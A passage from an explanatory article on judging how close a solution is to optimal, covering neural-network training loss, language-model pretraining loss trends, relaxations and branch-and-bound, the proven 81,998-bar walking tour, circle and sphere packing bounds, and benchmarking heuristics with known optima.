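Later proofs cover much smaller networks. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed that training a network with one hidden layer and smooth activations reaches the lowest loss if the number of weights exceeds roughly the square of the number of examples, or about a million weights for 1,000 examples. In 2021 Nguyen proved a similar result for deep ReLU networks with only one wide layer, whose width must grow like n, n² or n³ for n examples, depending on how the weights are initialised.

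The 2019 proofs describe an unusual kind of training, which Chizat, Oyallon and Bach named lazy training because the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model built around its random starting point. In their experiments, image-recognition networks trained this way performed worse on new images. The theorems therefore show how gradient descent can reach zero loss on a non-convex surface, but they probably don't describe how useful networks learn.

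These results are also compatible with the hardness results, because the two sets of results concern different networks. Bertschinger and colleagues note that a network with more hidden neurons than training examples can always fit the data exactly, unless the data give two different outputs for the same input. A hard instance therefore needs at least as many examples as hidden neurons.

A user whose squared loss reaches zero doesn't need any of these theorems. Squared errors cannot be negative, so zero is a proven lower bound, and a network that attains it is optimal on its training data. A loss of 0.001 is at most 0.001 above the optimum. (As a percentage of the solution's value, the proven gap would be 100%, so the absolute distance is more informative here.)

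### Small networks that get stuck

Without spare neurons, gradient descent often settles above the lowest possible loss. Safran and Shamir (2018) showed this on problems with a known optimum. They took a target network whose output is the sum of k ReLU neurons, drew random inputs from a normal distribution, and trained another network of the same form to reproduce the target's outputs. The target's own weights give a loss of zero, so any run that settles above zero has missed the optimum.

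A high share of runs ended in a bad local minimum, and that share grew with the size of the network. Computer arithmetic can't distinguish a true minimum from a very gentle slope, so Safran and Shamir also gave a computer-assisted proof for every k from 6 to 20. The proof bounds the slope and curvature near the point where the run stopped, which guarantees that a true local minimum with a loss above zero lies close by.

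Adding a few neurons beyond k drastically reduced the number of runs that got stuck, much as adding neurons after the first did in the two-example problem. But this evidence is experimental, so it doesn't guarantee the outcome of any single run.

Practitioners rarely know the lowest loss their network can reach. Measuring the slope and curvature of the loss can show that a run has reached a local minimum, but not whether a lower one exists.

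### A convex problem with the same optimum

Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With this penalty, the lowest possible loss is normally above zero, so a low loss alone doesn't show that training has reached the minimum. Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one output and weight decay is equivalent to a convex problem, which makes it possible to check whether training has reached the minimum for this kind of network.

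In the two-example problem, fixing the sign of w also fixes which examples activate the neuron, and the loss then has a single valley. With more inputs, the set of examples that activate a neuron is called its *activation pattern*, and the weights that produce a given pattern are those satisfying a list of linear inequalities.

The convex problem works as follows:

1. List every activation pattern that some set of weights can produce on the training inputs.
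2. Give each pattern two weight vectors, one that raises the output and one that lowers it, with inequalities that keep each vector inside its pattern.
3. Minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the length of each vector, over all the patterns at once.
4. Turn each vector that is not zero into one hidden neuron.

The result is an optimal network if the original design has enough hidden neurons to represent it, and n + 1 are always enough. Solvers for such convex problems also produce a lower bound on the loss as they run, so a user who stops early still has a proven limit on how far the loss is above the minimum.

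The amount of computation depends on the number of patterns, which in turn depends on the *rank* of the data, the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. For 100 examples in general position (without special alignments), the count is as follows.

| Rank of the data | Activation patterns for 100 examples |
|---|---|
| 2 | 200 |
| 3 | 9,902 |
| 10 | 3.8 trillion |
| 20 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

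The computation grows only polynomially with the number of examples when the rank of the data is fixed, but it grows exponentially with the rank. An image data set can easily have a rank in the hundreds. Solving a smaller convex problem with a sample of the patterns still yields a working network. But a better network may use the omitted patterns, so the smaller problem no longer gives a lower bound on the loss.

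### Text has no known floor

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate", where the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" given "I really like". The cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of such probabilities over many tokens. A loss of 0.69 means that the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about one half.

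Zero is a useless lower bound on the loss here, because text is not fully predictable. If half the people who write "I really like" continue with "chocolate" and half with "music", the best prediction gives each a probability of one half, and its average loss on that token is 0.69 nats. The lowest possible average loss depends on how often people actually write each continuation, which nobody knows. In 1951, Claude Shannon used experiments in which people guessed the next letter to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter. His lower figure assumed ideal guessing, so a better predictor could go below it.

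The lowest possible loss on new text cannot be higher than a loss that some model has already reached. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, as equivalent to training a compressor. A better predictor can encode the same text in fewer bits. In OpenAI's tests on its own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These figures correspond to compressing 1,000 tokens of code to about 179, 164 and 137 bytes.

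Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluator METR, fitted a trend to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The faster fall that followed shows that this plateau was not the lowest loss training could reach.

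Each fall proves that earlier models had not reached the lowest possible loss on this code, but it doesn't prove that training failed to find the best weights for GPT-4. Later models may differ in size, design and training data, and a network can be the best of its size and still have a higher loss than a larger one. Anyone who claims that a model is optimal therefore has to specify which models they are comparing it with.

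The measurements are imperfect because OpenAI's set of test code is small and the way models split text into tokens has changed over the years. If a model gives a word a probability of one quarter, the loss is 1.39 when the word is a single token. If the word is split into two tokens with probability one half each, the average loss per token is 0.69, although the prediction is no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that this makes direct comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic misleading, because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word.

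Newer models may also do better on OpenAI's test because their training includes more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured 19 models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, corrected for tokenisation, and found that the losses on the three were strongly correlated. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's loss curve also falls. The whole decline is therefore unlikely to be a measurement error.

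No one knows how much further the loss can fall. Pachocki forecasts that models will reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 and expects new capabilities to appear there, but this is not a bound on how low the loss can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that his post proposes that AI developers agree on limits for the loss, and lists as a difficulty that the lowest possible loss is unknown. Until someone proves a useful lower bound, a developer can report that a model has the lowest loss so far, but not what percentage above the optimum it is.

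### Why the lowest training loss is not the goal

Even a proof that training had reached the lowest loss would not show that the network would perform well on new data. A table that stores every training example with its answer has zero training loss but is useless for anything else. Neural networks can also memorise their training data. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a set of images with random ones, and standard networks still learned the label of every training image. With ten categories assigned at random, such a network can only be right about one time in ten on new images.

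Bertschinger and colleagues distinguish *training error*, which their theorem is about, from *generalisation error*, the error on new examples. They know of no direct way their hardness result affects generalisation. A network that stops short of the lowest training loss may well do better on new data, and developers often stop training early for this reason.

A developer with 100,000 examples might train on 80,000, use 10,000 to decide when to stop, and keep the last 10,000 for a final test. Suppose the training loss falls from 0.30 after ten passes through the data to 0.02 after fifty, while the loss on the examples used for stopping rises from 0.40 to 0.65. The developer should keep the weights from the tenth pass, even though their training loss is 15 times higher.

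The final 10,000 examples must play no part in choosing between versions. Suppose 20 versions are all truly 90% accurate and make independent mistakes. The best of them will score about 90.6% on average, by luck alone, so a developer who picks that version and reports its score will tend to overstate its accuracy.

Even a language model's loss on new text is a stand-in for what people want, which is help with writing, programming or mathematics. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3, which had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which, Kaplan notes, does not affect pretraining loss.

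Ivanov estimated how much such later improvements add. His fitted model predicts that, at the same pretraining loss, open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) gain 6.9 points a year on an index of capabilities, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. This is about half as fast as the best open-weight models improve overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the result also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

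A very useful model can also have a very high loss. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Yet it could still write excellent programs and proofs. Developers therefore also test models on tasks not used in training, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers or repairing faulty programs. They also use these tests to compare training methods.

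## Proving a solution optimal or bounding how far off it is

Nobody has a useful lower bound on the loss of a language model, but general methods can compute bounds for many routing, packing and scheduling problems. These bounds apply to a solution whichever optimiser produced it.

### Allowing fractions of items

Listing all eight packings proves that the three-item bag can hold at most 17. A shorter proof uses a *relaxation*, a version of the problem with looser rules that still allow every feasible solution of the original. The best value in the relaxed problem is therefore at least as good as the true optimum, which makes it a bound on that optimum.

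Loosening the rule that items must stay whole gives a tighter bound for the bag. The best packing then takes all of A, which weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 12, and fills the remaining 4 kilograms with four-fifths of B, worth 7.2. The total is 19.2, and since all the values are whole numbers, no packing of whole items can be worth more than 19. The proven gap for B and C, worth 17, is then 2/17, or about 12%, compared with 71% under the crude bound of 29.

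A simple calculation confirms the upper bound of 19.2. At a value of 1.8 per kilogram, the 10 kilograms the bag can hold would be worth 18. Item A is worth 12, which is 1.2 more than the 10.8 its weight gives at that rate. B is worth exactly the 9 its weight gives, and C is worth 1 less than its weight gives. Only A exceeds the rate, so no packing can be worth more than 18 + 1.2 = 19.2.

The price of 1.8 is a *certificate*, a piece of data that lets someone else check a claim without repeating the search. A relaxation with a linear objective and linear constraints is called a linear program, and it always has such prices, known as a dual solution. Any price gives a valid bound, though some bounds are weaker. For instance, a price of 2 per kilogram gives a bound of 20.

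The bound given by any price also holds for fractional packings, one of which is worth 19.2. No price can therefore bring the bound below 19.2, so pricing alone cannot prove that 17 is optimal.

### Splitting into cases

*Branch-and-bound* divides the solutions into cases and bounds the best value in each. If A is in the bag, 4 kilograms remain and neither B nor C fits, so the best value is 12. If A is out, B and C fit together and the best value is 17. Every packing either includes A or leaves it out, so 17 is the optimum.

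On larger instances, the method solves a separate relaxation for each case, and many cases need splitting again. It discards a case once its bound shows that it cannot beat the best solution found so far. If a packing worth 17 is already known, a case with a bound of 16.5 can be discarded, however many packings it contains.

The full procedure for turning a good solution into a guaranteed one is as follows:

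1. Check every constraint and recompute the objective, in exact arithmetic if possible.
2. Solve a relaxation to obtain a bound, and compute the proven gap.
3. If the gap is too large, add constraints that every feasible solution satisfies but the relaxed solution breaks. These are called *cutting planes*.
4. When new constraints stop helping, split the problem into cases and repeat steps 2 and 3 in each, discarding cases that cannot beat the best solution.
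5. If no cases remain, the best solution is optimal. If the budget runs out first, the weakest bound among the open cases holds for the whole problem, so report the gap it leaves.
6. Keep the data that someone else would need to check the bound.

### The shortest walk to 81,998 bars

In 2025 a team that included William Cook at the University of Waterloo and Keld Helsgaun at Roskilde University proved that it had found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives the number of possible tours as roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The instance consists of 3,361,795,003 walking times, one for each pair of bars, which the team computed with the routing software OSRM.

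Helsgaun wrote LKH, the standard heuristic program for the travelling salesman problem. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, he received the walking times on 10 December 2024 and had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds an hour later. The next day, merging 47 LKH tours gave one of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days of walking. By 14 December three independent runs had reached the same length, which made the team confident that the tour was optimal but did not prove it. The one-hour tour turned out to be 0.09% too long.

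The proof needed a lower bound of 15,386,177 seconds. The relaxation gives each link between two bars a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tour uses the link and 0 means it doesn't. A tour arrives at each bar once and leaves once, so the values of the links at each bar must add up to 2. These rules are called the *degree equations*.

Degree equations alone allow solutions that aren't tours. Suppose there are three stops on each side of a river, with 1 minute between stops on the same side and 10 minutes between stops on opposite sides. Two separate triangles, one on each bank, satisfy every degree equation and take 6 minutes in total. A tour must leave any group of stops and come back, so a *subtour inequality* rules out the triangles by requiring the links between the group and all other stops to have a total value of at least 2. The link values add up to 6, and at least 2 of that must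 now cross the river, so the bound rises to 4 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 24 minutes. A 24-minute tour exists, so it is optimal.

Fractional solutions can still satisfy these rules. Suppose each stop is 1 minute from a partner directly across the river, 2 minutes from the stops on its own side and 3 minutes from the other stops across. The relaxation can give the three short crossings the value 1 and the six same-side links the value one half. This solution satisfies the degree equations and subtour inequalities and takes 9 minutes. But a real tour crosses the river an even number of times, so if it uses all three short crossings, it must also use a longer one. The total value of the short crossings can therefore exceed that of the long ones by at most 2. Adding this constraint raises the bound to 10 minutes, the length of the best tour.

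Concorde, the team's exact solver, looks for such constraints automatically. There are far too many to list in advance, so it adds only those that the current relaxed solution breaks, solves again and repeats. The team spent January and part of February 2025 strengthening the relaxation in this way and then turned to branch-and-bound. A typical split separates the tours that use a certain link from those that don't. Before each split, the software tried 16 possible splits and computed bounds for both cases of each.

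| Instance | Stops | Year solved | Subproblems | CPU-years | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US historic sites | 49,603 | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 | 10 |
| UK pubs | 49,687 | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 | 18 |
| Dutch monuments | 57,912 | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 | 6 |
| Japanese convenience stores | 40,426 | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 | 2 |
| Korean bars | 81,998 | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 | 3 |

The Korean proof ran on many processor cores and took the equivalent of 44 years on one. Branch-and-bound accounted for 10.2 of those years, so most of the computing went into strengthening the relaxation before splitting. The team doesn't know whether its new strategy or luck made the search so small, because the computation was too large to repeat.

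The heuristic tour helped the proof in several ways. A subproblem with a lower bound of 15,390,000 seconds cannot contain a better tour than the one of 15,386,177 seconds, so Concorde can discard it. If the best known tour were the one-hour tour of 15,399,990 seconds, Concorde would have to keep that subproblem open. Concorde can also delete a link if the bound shows that any tour using it would be longer than the best one known. The gap between the lower bound and the tour's length also helped the team decide when to stop adding constraints and start splitting the problem. As a check, the team set the starting limit one second above the length of the known tour, so that the search would have to find an optimal tour again.

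The result holds for the OSRM walking times, so the proof no longer applies if a footpath closes and those times change. The tour is the largest on a road map to be proved optimal. According to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, the largest solved instance of any kind comes from chip design and dates from 2005–06. Most users have much smaller problems, and Concorde solved a 2,141-stop tour of the Korean city of Daejeon with its default settings.

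### Thirty-two circles in a square

For some problems, bounds stay loose even on small instances. One example is placing 32 non-overlapping circles of any sizes in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, by Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, reports a packing with a sum of 2.93957, slightly better than one from AlphaEvolve. Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, last updated on 16 August 2026, still listed that packing as the best known, but not as proved optimal.

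An upper bound follows from the area of the square:

1. A circle of radius r has area πr². The circles don't overlap and lie inside a square of area 1, so the squares of their radii add up to at most 1/π.
2. For any 32 numbers, the square of their sum is at most 32 times the sum of their squares. The difference between the two is the sum of (a − b)² over all pairs of the numbers, which cannot be negative.
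3. The square of the total radius is therefore at most 32/π, so the total is at most √(32/π) ≈ 3.19154.

The proven gap is (3.19154 − 2.93957)/2.93957, or 8.57%. Reaching the upper bound would require 32 equal circles that cover the whole square, which is impossible because circles leave spaces between them. The best known packing covers about 86.6% of the square. Using that area instead of the full area in the same calculation gives 2.970, which is 1% above the packing's score. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from counting the spaces as covered, and the packing may well be optimal.

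*A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) tightens the area bound for 26 circles by accounting for the spaces between them. The proof divides the square into 26 straight-sided cells, one around each circle. A six-sided cell around a circle of radius r has an area of at least 3.464r², while the circle's own area is 3.142r², and a cell with fewer sides has a larger minimum area. Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of regions, edges and corners in a flat map, shows that the cells have fewer than six sides on average. Replacing π with 3.464 in the area bound lowers it from 2.877 to 2.740, and a closer analysis of the cells along the square's edges lowers it to 2.717. The best known packing of 26 circles scores 2.63598, so the proven gap falls from 9.1% to 3.07%.

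Agarwal's edge analysis covers only 26 circles, but the six-sided argument works for any number. For 32 circles, the six-sided argument gives a bound of about 3.039 and a gap of 3.4%.

### Splitting continuous ranges

Branch-and-bound could in principle close the gap, but positions and radii vary continuously, so it can't split cases by whether an item is included. *Spatial branch-and-bound* splits ranges of values instead. For example, one case might place a circle's centre in the left half of the square and another in the right half. The open-source solver SCIP and the commercial solver FICO Xpress both use this method.

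In each case, the solver replaces products of variables with linear constraints. Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, and w stands for their product. The constraints w ≤ x, w ≤ y, w ≥ 0 and w ≥ x + y − 1 hold for all such x and y, so they never exclude a feasible solution. At x = y = 0.5 they allow any w from 0 to 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. Halving the range of x halves the largest possible error, so the bound improves as the ranges shrink.

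With 32 circles, this takes an enormous number of splits. There are 96 unknowns and 496 pairs of circles that must not overlap, and each packing appears about 2.6 × 10^35 times because the circles can be numbered in any order. Berthold and colleagues note that, on their own, the solvers start from a bound that gives every circle a radius of one half. The radii then add up to 16, more than five times the best known score, so the team added the area inequality to its model. In similar experiments with polygons, the solvers proved optimality only for some packings of up to five pieces. With six or more, they generally did not improve on the bound from the area inequality, and the median gap ranged from about 10% to 15%, depending on the shapes.

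### When a bound catches up

Finding a construction and proving a matching bound often happen separately, and the proof can come decades later. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a tool for finding constructions, not for proving bounds that hold for all constructions.

The Heilbronn triangle problem is to place n points in a square of area 1 so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Comellas and Yebra used simulated annealing in 2002 to find the best known arrangements for nine and ten points. In *Solving the Heilbronn Triangle Problem using Global Optimization Methods* (2025), Modir, Monji and Kocuk used the commercial solver Gurobi to compute an upper bound that matches the nine-point value, which took about a day.

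Sudermann-Merx (2026), in *From Global Optimization to Exact Coordinates*, reduced this to about eight minutes on a laptop and also matched the ten-point value in 6.6 hours. With nine points, Gurobi found an arrangement with the optimal value within 15 seconds in every run and spent almost all the remaining time improving the bound.

Most of the speed came from a theorem. Sudermann-Merx proved that an optimal arrangement that doesn't occupy two neighbouring corners has at least five points on the edges of the square, and used this to fix several coordinates in advance. Two separate models covered the arrangements that do occupy neighbouring corners. Without the fixed coordinates, the gap for nine points was still 17% after four hours. When a solver makes no progress on the bound, proving something about optimal solutions may therefore help more than buying more computing time.

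Gurobi's upper bounds come from rounded computer arithmetic, so Sudermann-Merx does not count them as mathematical proofs. For ten points, an arrangement checked in exact arithmetic has a smallest triangle of area 0.0465374, and the numerical upper bound is 0.0465430, about 0.012% higher. Mathematicians have rigorously proved optimality for up to eight points.

Program evolution has also contributed to results with complete proofs. Erdős problem 1026 asks what share of a sequence's total can always be found in a subsequence that only rises or only falls. According to daily.dev's *The story of Erdős problem 1026*, numerical searches with AlphaEvolve helped researchers guess an exact formula. Researchers then used an AI-assisted literature search to connect the problem to recent theorems on packing squares, which led to a proof that the formula is optimal.

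### A method too weak for the best known packing

A gap between the best known solution and the bound may remain because the bounding method is too weak to close it, and sometimes mathematicians can prove this. The sphere packing problem is to find how densely equal spheres can fill space in a given number of dimensions. According to *Optimal Extensions of Cross-Sections* (2026), mathematicians have solved it only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 8 and 24.

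Cohn and Elkies introduced the standard upper bound on sphere-packing density in 2003. It uses a function f that is zero or negative at every distance of r or more from the origin, and whose Fourier transform, which describes f as a combination of waves, is never negative. Suppose the sphere centres form a regular lattice, with one at the origin and all at least r apart. If we add up f over the centres, only the one at the origin can contribute a positive amount, so the sum is at most f(0).

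By the Poisson summation theorem, this sum also equals the number of centres per unit volume times a sum of values of the Fourier transform. None of those values is negative, and one is the value at zero, so the number of centres per unit volume is at most f(0) divided by the transform's value at zero. A similar argument covers packings that are not lattices.

Every suitable f gives a valid bound, just as every price per kilogram gives one for the bag. In dimensions 8 and 24, mathematicians found functions whose bounds equal the density of a known packing, which proves that packing optimal. Jumagulov (2026), in *A dual linear programming bound for sphere packing in dimension 36*, proved that no suitable f gives a bound equal to the density of the best known packing in 36 dimensions.

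That packing has about 4.44 centres per unit volume when the spheres have radius 1. Jumagulov constructed a solution to the dual problem, which limits this method just as the fractional packing worth 19.2 limits pricing for the bag. No choice of f can give a bound below 146.1, which is 32.91 times the best known density. The best bound computed so far is about 52 times that density, so a better f could reduce that factor to about 33 at best.

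This could be because the method is too weak or because a much denser packing exists. *Optimal Extensions of Cross-Sections* reports denser packings in dimensions 38 to 43, where the records had stood for decades, and simulated annealing found the one in dimension 43. But these results don't show that an improvement by a factor of 33 is possible.

Proving the method too weak in dimension 36 would require an upper bound below 146.1 from another method. Jumagulov lists 3, 4, 5, 6, 12 and 16 as the dimensions where researchers have proved the method too weak. Li's *Dual Linear Programming Bounds for Sphere Packing via Discrete Reductions* (2022) proved this for dimensions 3, 4 and 5. In October, *Epi* (2026) added dimensions 10 and 11, using dual solutions found by an AI research agent.

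### Checking the proof

A solution that a solver reports as "optimal" is optimal only within the solver's tolerances. By default, Gurobi accepts a relative gap of 0.01% and constraint violations of up to one millionth. On the Korean instance, a tour about 1,500 seconds too long would pass as optimal under that gap. Small violations can also put the reported score above the true optimum. For the Heilbronn problem with eight points, Sudermann-Merx obtained 0.07237703 from Gurobi, although the exact optimum is about 0.07237642. Users should therefore check both settings, tighten them if the differences matter, and report the final gap with any claim of optimality.

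A solver may accept a solution that slightly violates the constraints. With a relative tolerance of one millionth, it could accept a bag that weighs 10.00001 kilograms when the limit is 10. Berthold and colleagues left small margins around each shape during the search and then adjusted the result with high-precision arithmetic to remove any overlap. Agarwal wrote the position and radius of each of the 26 circles as exact fractions, then used whole-number arithmetic to check all 104 constraints that keep the circles inside the square and all 325 that keep pairs from overlapping. The same approach works for results from program evolution. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes rounding the numerical solution to fractions and then replacing each logarithm with a slightly larger or smaller fraction, chosen so that the error cannot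 make an invalid result pass the check.

Computed bounds must also allow for rounding error. *Interval arithmetic* keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number and always rounds them outwards. If π lies between 3.14 and 3.15, then 2π lies between 6.28 and 6.30. This proves that 2π is below 6.31, but not that it is below 6.29, even though that is true. When a comparison is undecided like this, the program must use more digits or report failure. Agarwal's program makes 618 checks of this kind and stops with an error if any comparison remains undecided.

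Rounded arithmetic can fail badly in such proofs. When Jumagulov tried to solve the dual problem for dimension 36 with 300 digits of precision, the software returned solutions that violated the problem's constraints. The final certificate uses exact fractions, and a separate program checks the bound's most delicate constants. Jumagulov built the certificate with Anthropic's Claude models and cross-checked the computations with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but anyone can rerun the checks, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the models.

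AI can also make an old proof plan practical. *Optimal Radius Ratio of Compact Nonuniform Packings* (2026) describes a strategy its author devised in 2019 for proving a result about packings of unequal circles. The author could not make the required interval computations run fast enough, but ChatGPT later wrote programs that did.

A program that checks numbers doesn't check the mathematical argument around them. Agarwal's program, for example, relies on geometric reasoning about the cells that it doesn't check. In a Lean proof, the computer checks that argument too. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026) reports that people and an AI model called Gauss together wrote a complete Lean proof that E8, the best known packing in eight dimensions, is optimal. A user of such a proof still has to read the theorem's statement and definitions, because Lean also accepts a correct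 proof of a weaker claim.

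## Judging a solution when no useful bound exists

For many problems, nobody can compute a bound tight enough to help. Rardin and Uzsoy give the example of timetabling, where costs depend on pairs of events, such as two exams with students in common, and no good lower bounds exist for large instances. The strongest substitute is to test the method on instances with a known optimum. Next comes comparison with best-known solutions, followed by agreement between repeated runs and statistical estimates of the optimum. None of these proves how close the user's own solution is to optimal, and each can mislead.

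### Small instances with a known optimum

In capacitated vehicle routing, vehicles with limited space start from a depot and serve a list of customers, and the goal is to minimise the total distance. *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* (Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the XML set, 10,000 instances with 100 customers each, all with known optimal solutions. The instances vary in depot position, customer clustering, order size and route length. Because the optima are known, a tester can measure exactly how far a heuristic falls short on each instance and stop a run as soon as it reaches the optimum.

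The result may not carry over to larger instances. Queiroga and colleagues ran eight heuristics on instances of different sizes. On the XML set, HGS-CVRP, which evolves a population of solutions, had the best average quality. On instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers, its average run was 1.36% worse than the best solution that any of the eight found, while the average run of AILS-II, which keeps refining a single solution, was 0.07% worse. A user who chose a method from the XML results alone would have picked the wrong one for a large instance, although HGS-CVRP is not designed for more than 1,000 customers, according to its documentation.

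The performance of neural solvers can drop even more. *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems*, a 2023 paper, reports that four neural methods came within 2.1% to 3.0% of the optimum on one XML instance. On a 3,000-customer instance from the same kind of generator, they were 11% to 34% worse than a reference solution.

Rardin and Uzsoy call checking heuristics against exact solutions of small instances their least favourite test, except for heuristics that replace an exact method only because it is too slow. An evolutionary algorithm can try most of the packings of a 10-item bag but almost none of a 60-item one, so it looks better on small instances than on large ones. A rule that builds a solution in one pass may look worse than it is, because one wrong choice can lose a large share of a small total. Some problems become easier with size. In quadratic assignment,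 which includes many timetabling problems, every heuristic comes close to the optimum as the instance grows towards infinity.

### Planting a solution

A tester who needs large instances can choose the optimal solution first and build the instance around it. Rardin and Uzsoy give a general recipe, and the three-item bag can illustrate it:

1. Choose the constraints and a solution to plant. Here the limit is 10 kilograms, the items weigh 6, 5 and 5, and the planted solution is B and C, which fill the bag.
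2. Find extra constraints that every feasible solution satisfies and the planted one meets exactly. A and B together are too heavy, and so are A and C, so a packing can hold at most one item from each pair. The planted solution holds exactly one from each.
3. Choose a price of zero or more for each constraint, for example 1 per kilogram, 4 for the pair A and B, and 3 for the pair A and C.
4. Set the values. A planted item is worth the sum of the prices that apply to it, so B is worth 5 + 4 = 9 and C is worth 5 + 3 = 8. Any other item is worth at most that sum. For A the sum is 6 + 4 + 3 = 13, and 12 will do.
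5. Publish the weights and values, and keep the prices and extra constraints hidden.

A packing's value is at most the total price of the weight and pairs it uses, and it can use at most 10 kilograms and one item from each pair. The optimum is therefore at most 10 + 4 + 3 = 17, which B and C reach. The weights and values are the same as in the original bag, where the value-per-kilogram rule stops at 12, so a planted optimum can still be hard for a heuristic to find.

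Step 2 is needed because, with only a price per kilogram, the planted items would have the highest value per kilogram and the simple rule would find them.

Researchers have written generators of this kind for the travelling salesman problem, graph partitioning and maximum clique, among others. The instances can be as large as the tester likes, but their hidden structure may suit some methods better than others. For example, an exact solver that adds the same extra constraints as cutting planes may solve them unusually easily. Generating the instances also requires many known valid constraints, which exist for classic problems but rarely for a real timetable with dozens of local rules.

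### Tables that list every candidate

Neural architecture search looks for the best network design by varying choices such as the types of layer and the connections between them. Scoring one design means training it, which takes a lot of computation, so some researchers have trained every design in a limited set and published the results. NAS-Bench-101, published in 2019, covers about 423,000 small image-recognition networks, with results from three training runs for each. An optimiser can look up scores in this table, and its final choice can be ranked exactly against every other design in the set.

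The rank is informative only alongside the number of lookups. Suppose a method looks up 3,000 designs and the best one ranks in the top 0.1%. Random guessing would do the same about 95% of the time, since the chance that 3,000 random picks all miss the top 0.1% is 0.999^3000, or about 5%.

The top network's rank in the table is also partly due to luck, because training results vary from run to run, and the highest of 423,000 noisy averages probably overstates that network's true performance. The table covers only the designs its makers chose to include, so a better network may exist outside it.

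### What a long-standing record is worth

When an instance has no known optimum, researchers usually compare a solution with the best-known one. The routing library CVRPLib records the best-known solutions for its instances. Its X set has 100 instances with 100 to 1,000 customers, and researchers have proved that 61 of the best-known solutions are optimal. Nobody has improved any of the 100 since June 2021. Queiroga and colleagues report a widespread belief that most of the other 39 are also optimal and that the rest are less than 0.01% from the optimum.

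The belief rests on failed attempts to beat the records. Several strong algorithms ran for a long time on these instances, especially during a research competition in 2021–22, and found nothing better. The age of a record means little by itself, since the sphere-packing records beaten in dimensions 38 to 43 were decades old. A record is much better evidence when many people have tried to beat it with different methods than when one team set it and nobody else has tried.

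Rardin and Uzsoy are most sceptical of records that come from the experiment itself, particularly if similar methods produced all the results. When Queiroga and colleagues set the first records for their 100 largest instances, AILS-II produced 93 of them, so its best results were on average 0.00% from the records. In a 30-day contest in early 2026, other teams improved 99 of the 100 records, by up to 0.42%.

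A heuristic's gap to the optimum is roughly its gap to the best-known solution plus that solution's own gap to the optimum. If a heuristic returns a route of 10,100 kilometres and the record is 10,000, the reported gap is 1%. If the optimum is 9,900, the real gap is 2.02%. On the X set, the records' own gap is probably below 0.01%, which hardly matters for a heuristic 0.5% behind the records but could matter when two methods differ by 0.01%.

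On less studied instances, the hidden part of the gap can be large. In the 2023 neural routing paper, the best of the four neural methods had a gap of 3.10% on a 4,000-customer instance, measured against a solution from the HGS heuristic. In Queiroga and colleagues' tests on the two instances closest to that size, two-hour runs of HGS-CVRP averaged 1.3% and 1.9% above the best solution found. If the reference had a similar error, the neural method's real gap would be between 4.5% and 5.1%. The reference runs took between hours and days, so their error may well be smaller, but readers can't tell from the published gap. Anyone who reports a gap should therefore also give the objective value, the reference value, and the reference's source and date, so that others can correct the gap if a better solution is found.

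A percentage gap also shrinks when the objective includes a fixed amount that no solution can avoid. If a tour of 10 links has length 110 and the record is 100, the gap is 10%. Adding 100 to the length of every link makes the totals 1,110 and 1,100 and reduces the gap to 0.9%, although the two tours are the same. Rardin and Uzsoy advise choosing the form of the ratio that shows the largest error.

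### How many agreeing runs are enough

If no record exists, a user can run the same method several times with different random seeds and check whether the results agree. Three runs on the Korean bar tour agreed and had found the optimum, but three runs are very few.

Suppose a better region exists and each independent run has a 5% chance of ending there. The chance that three runs all miss it is 0.95³, or 86%. A user needs 59 runs for at least a 95% chance of reaching it, because the chance that all 59 miss is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

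| Share of runs that reach the better region | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
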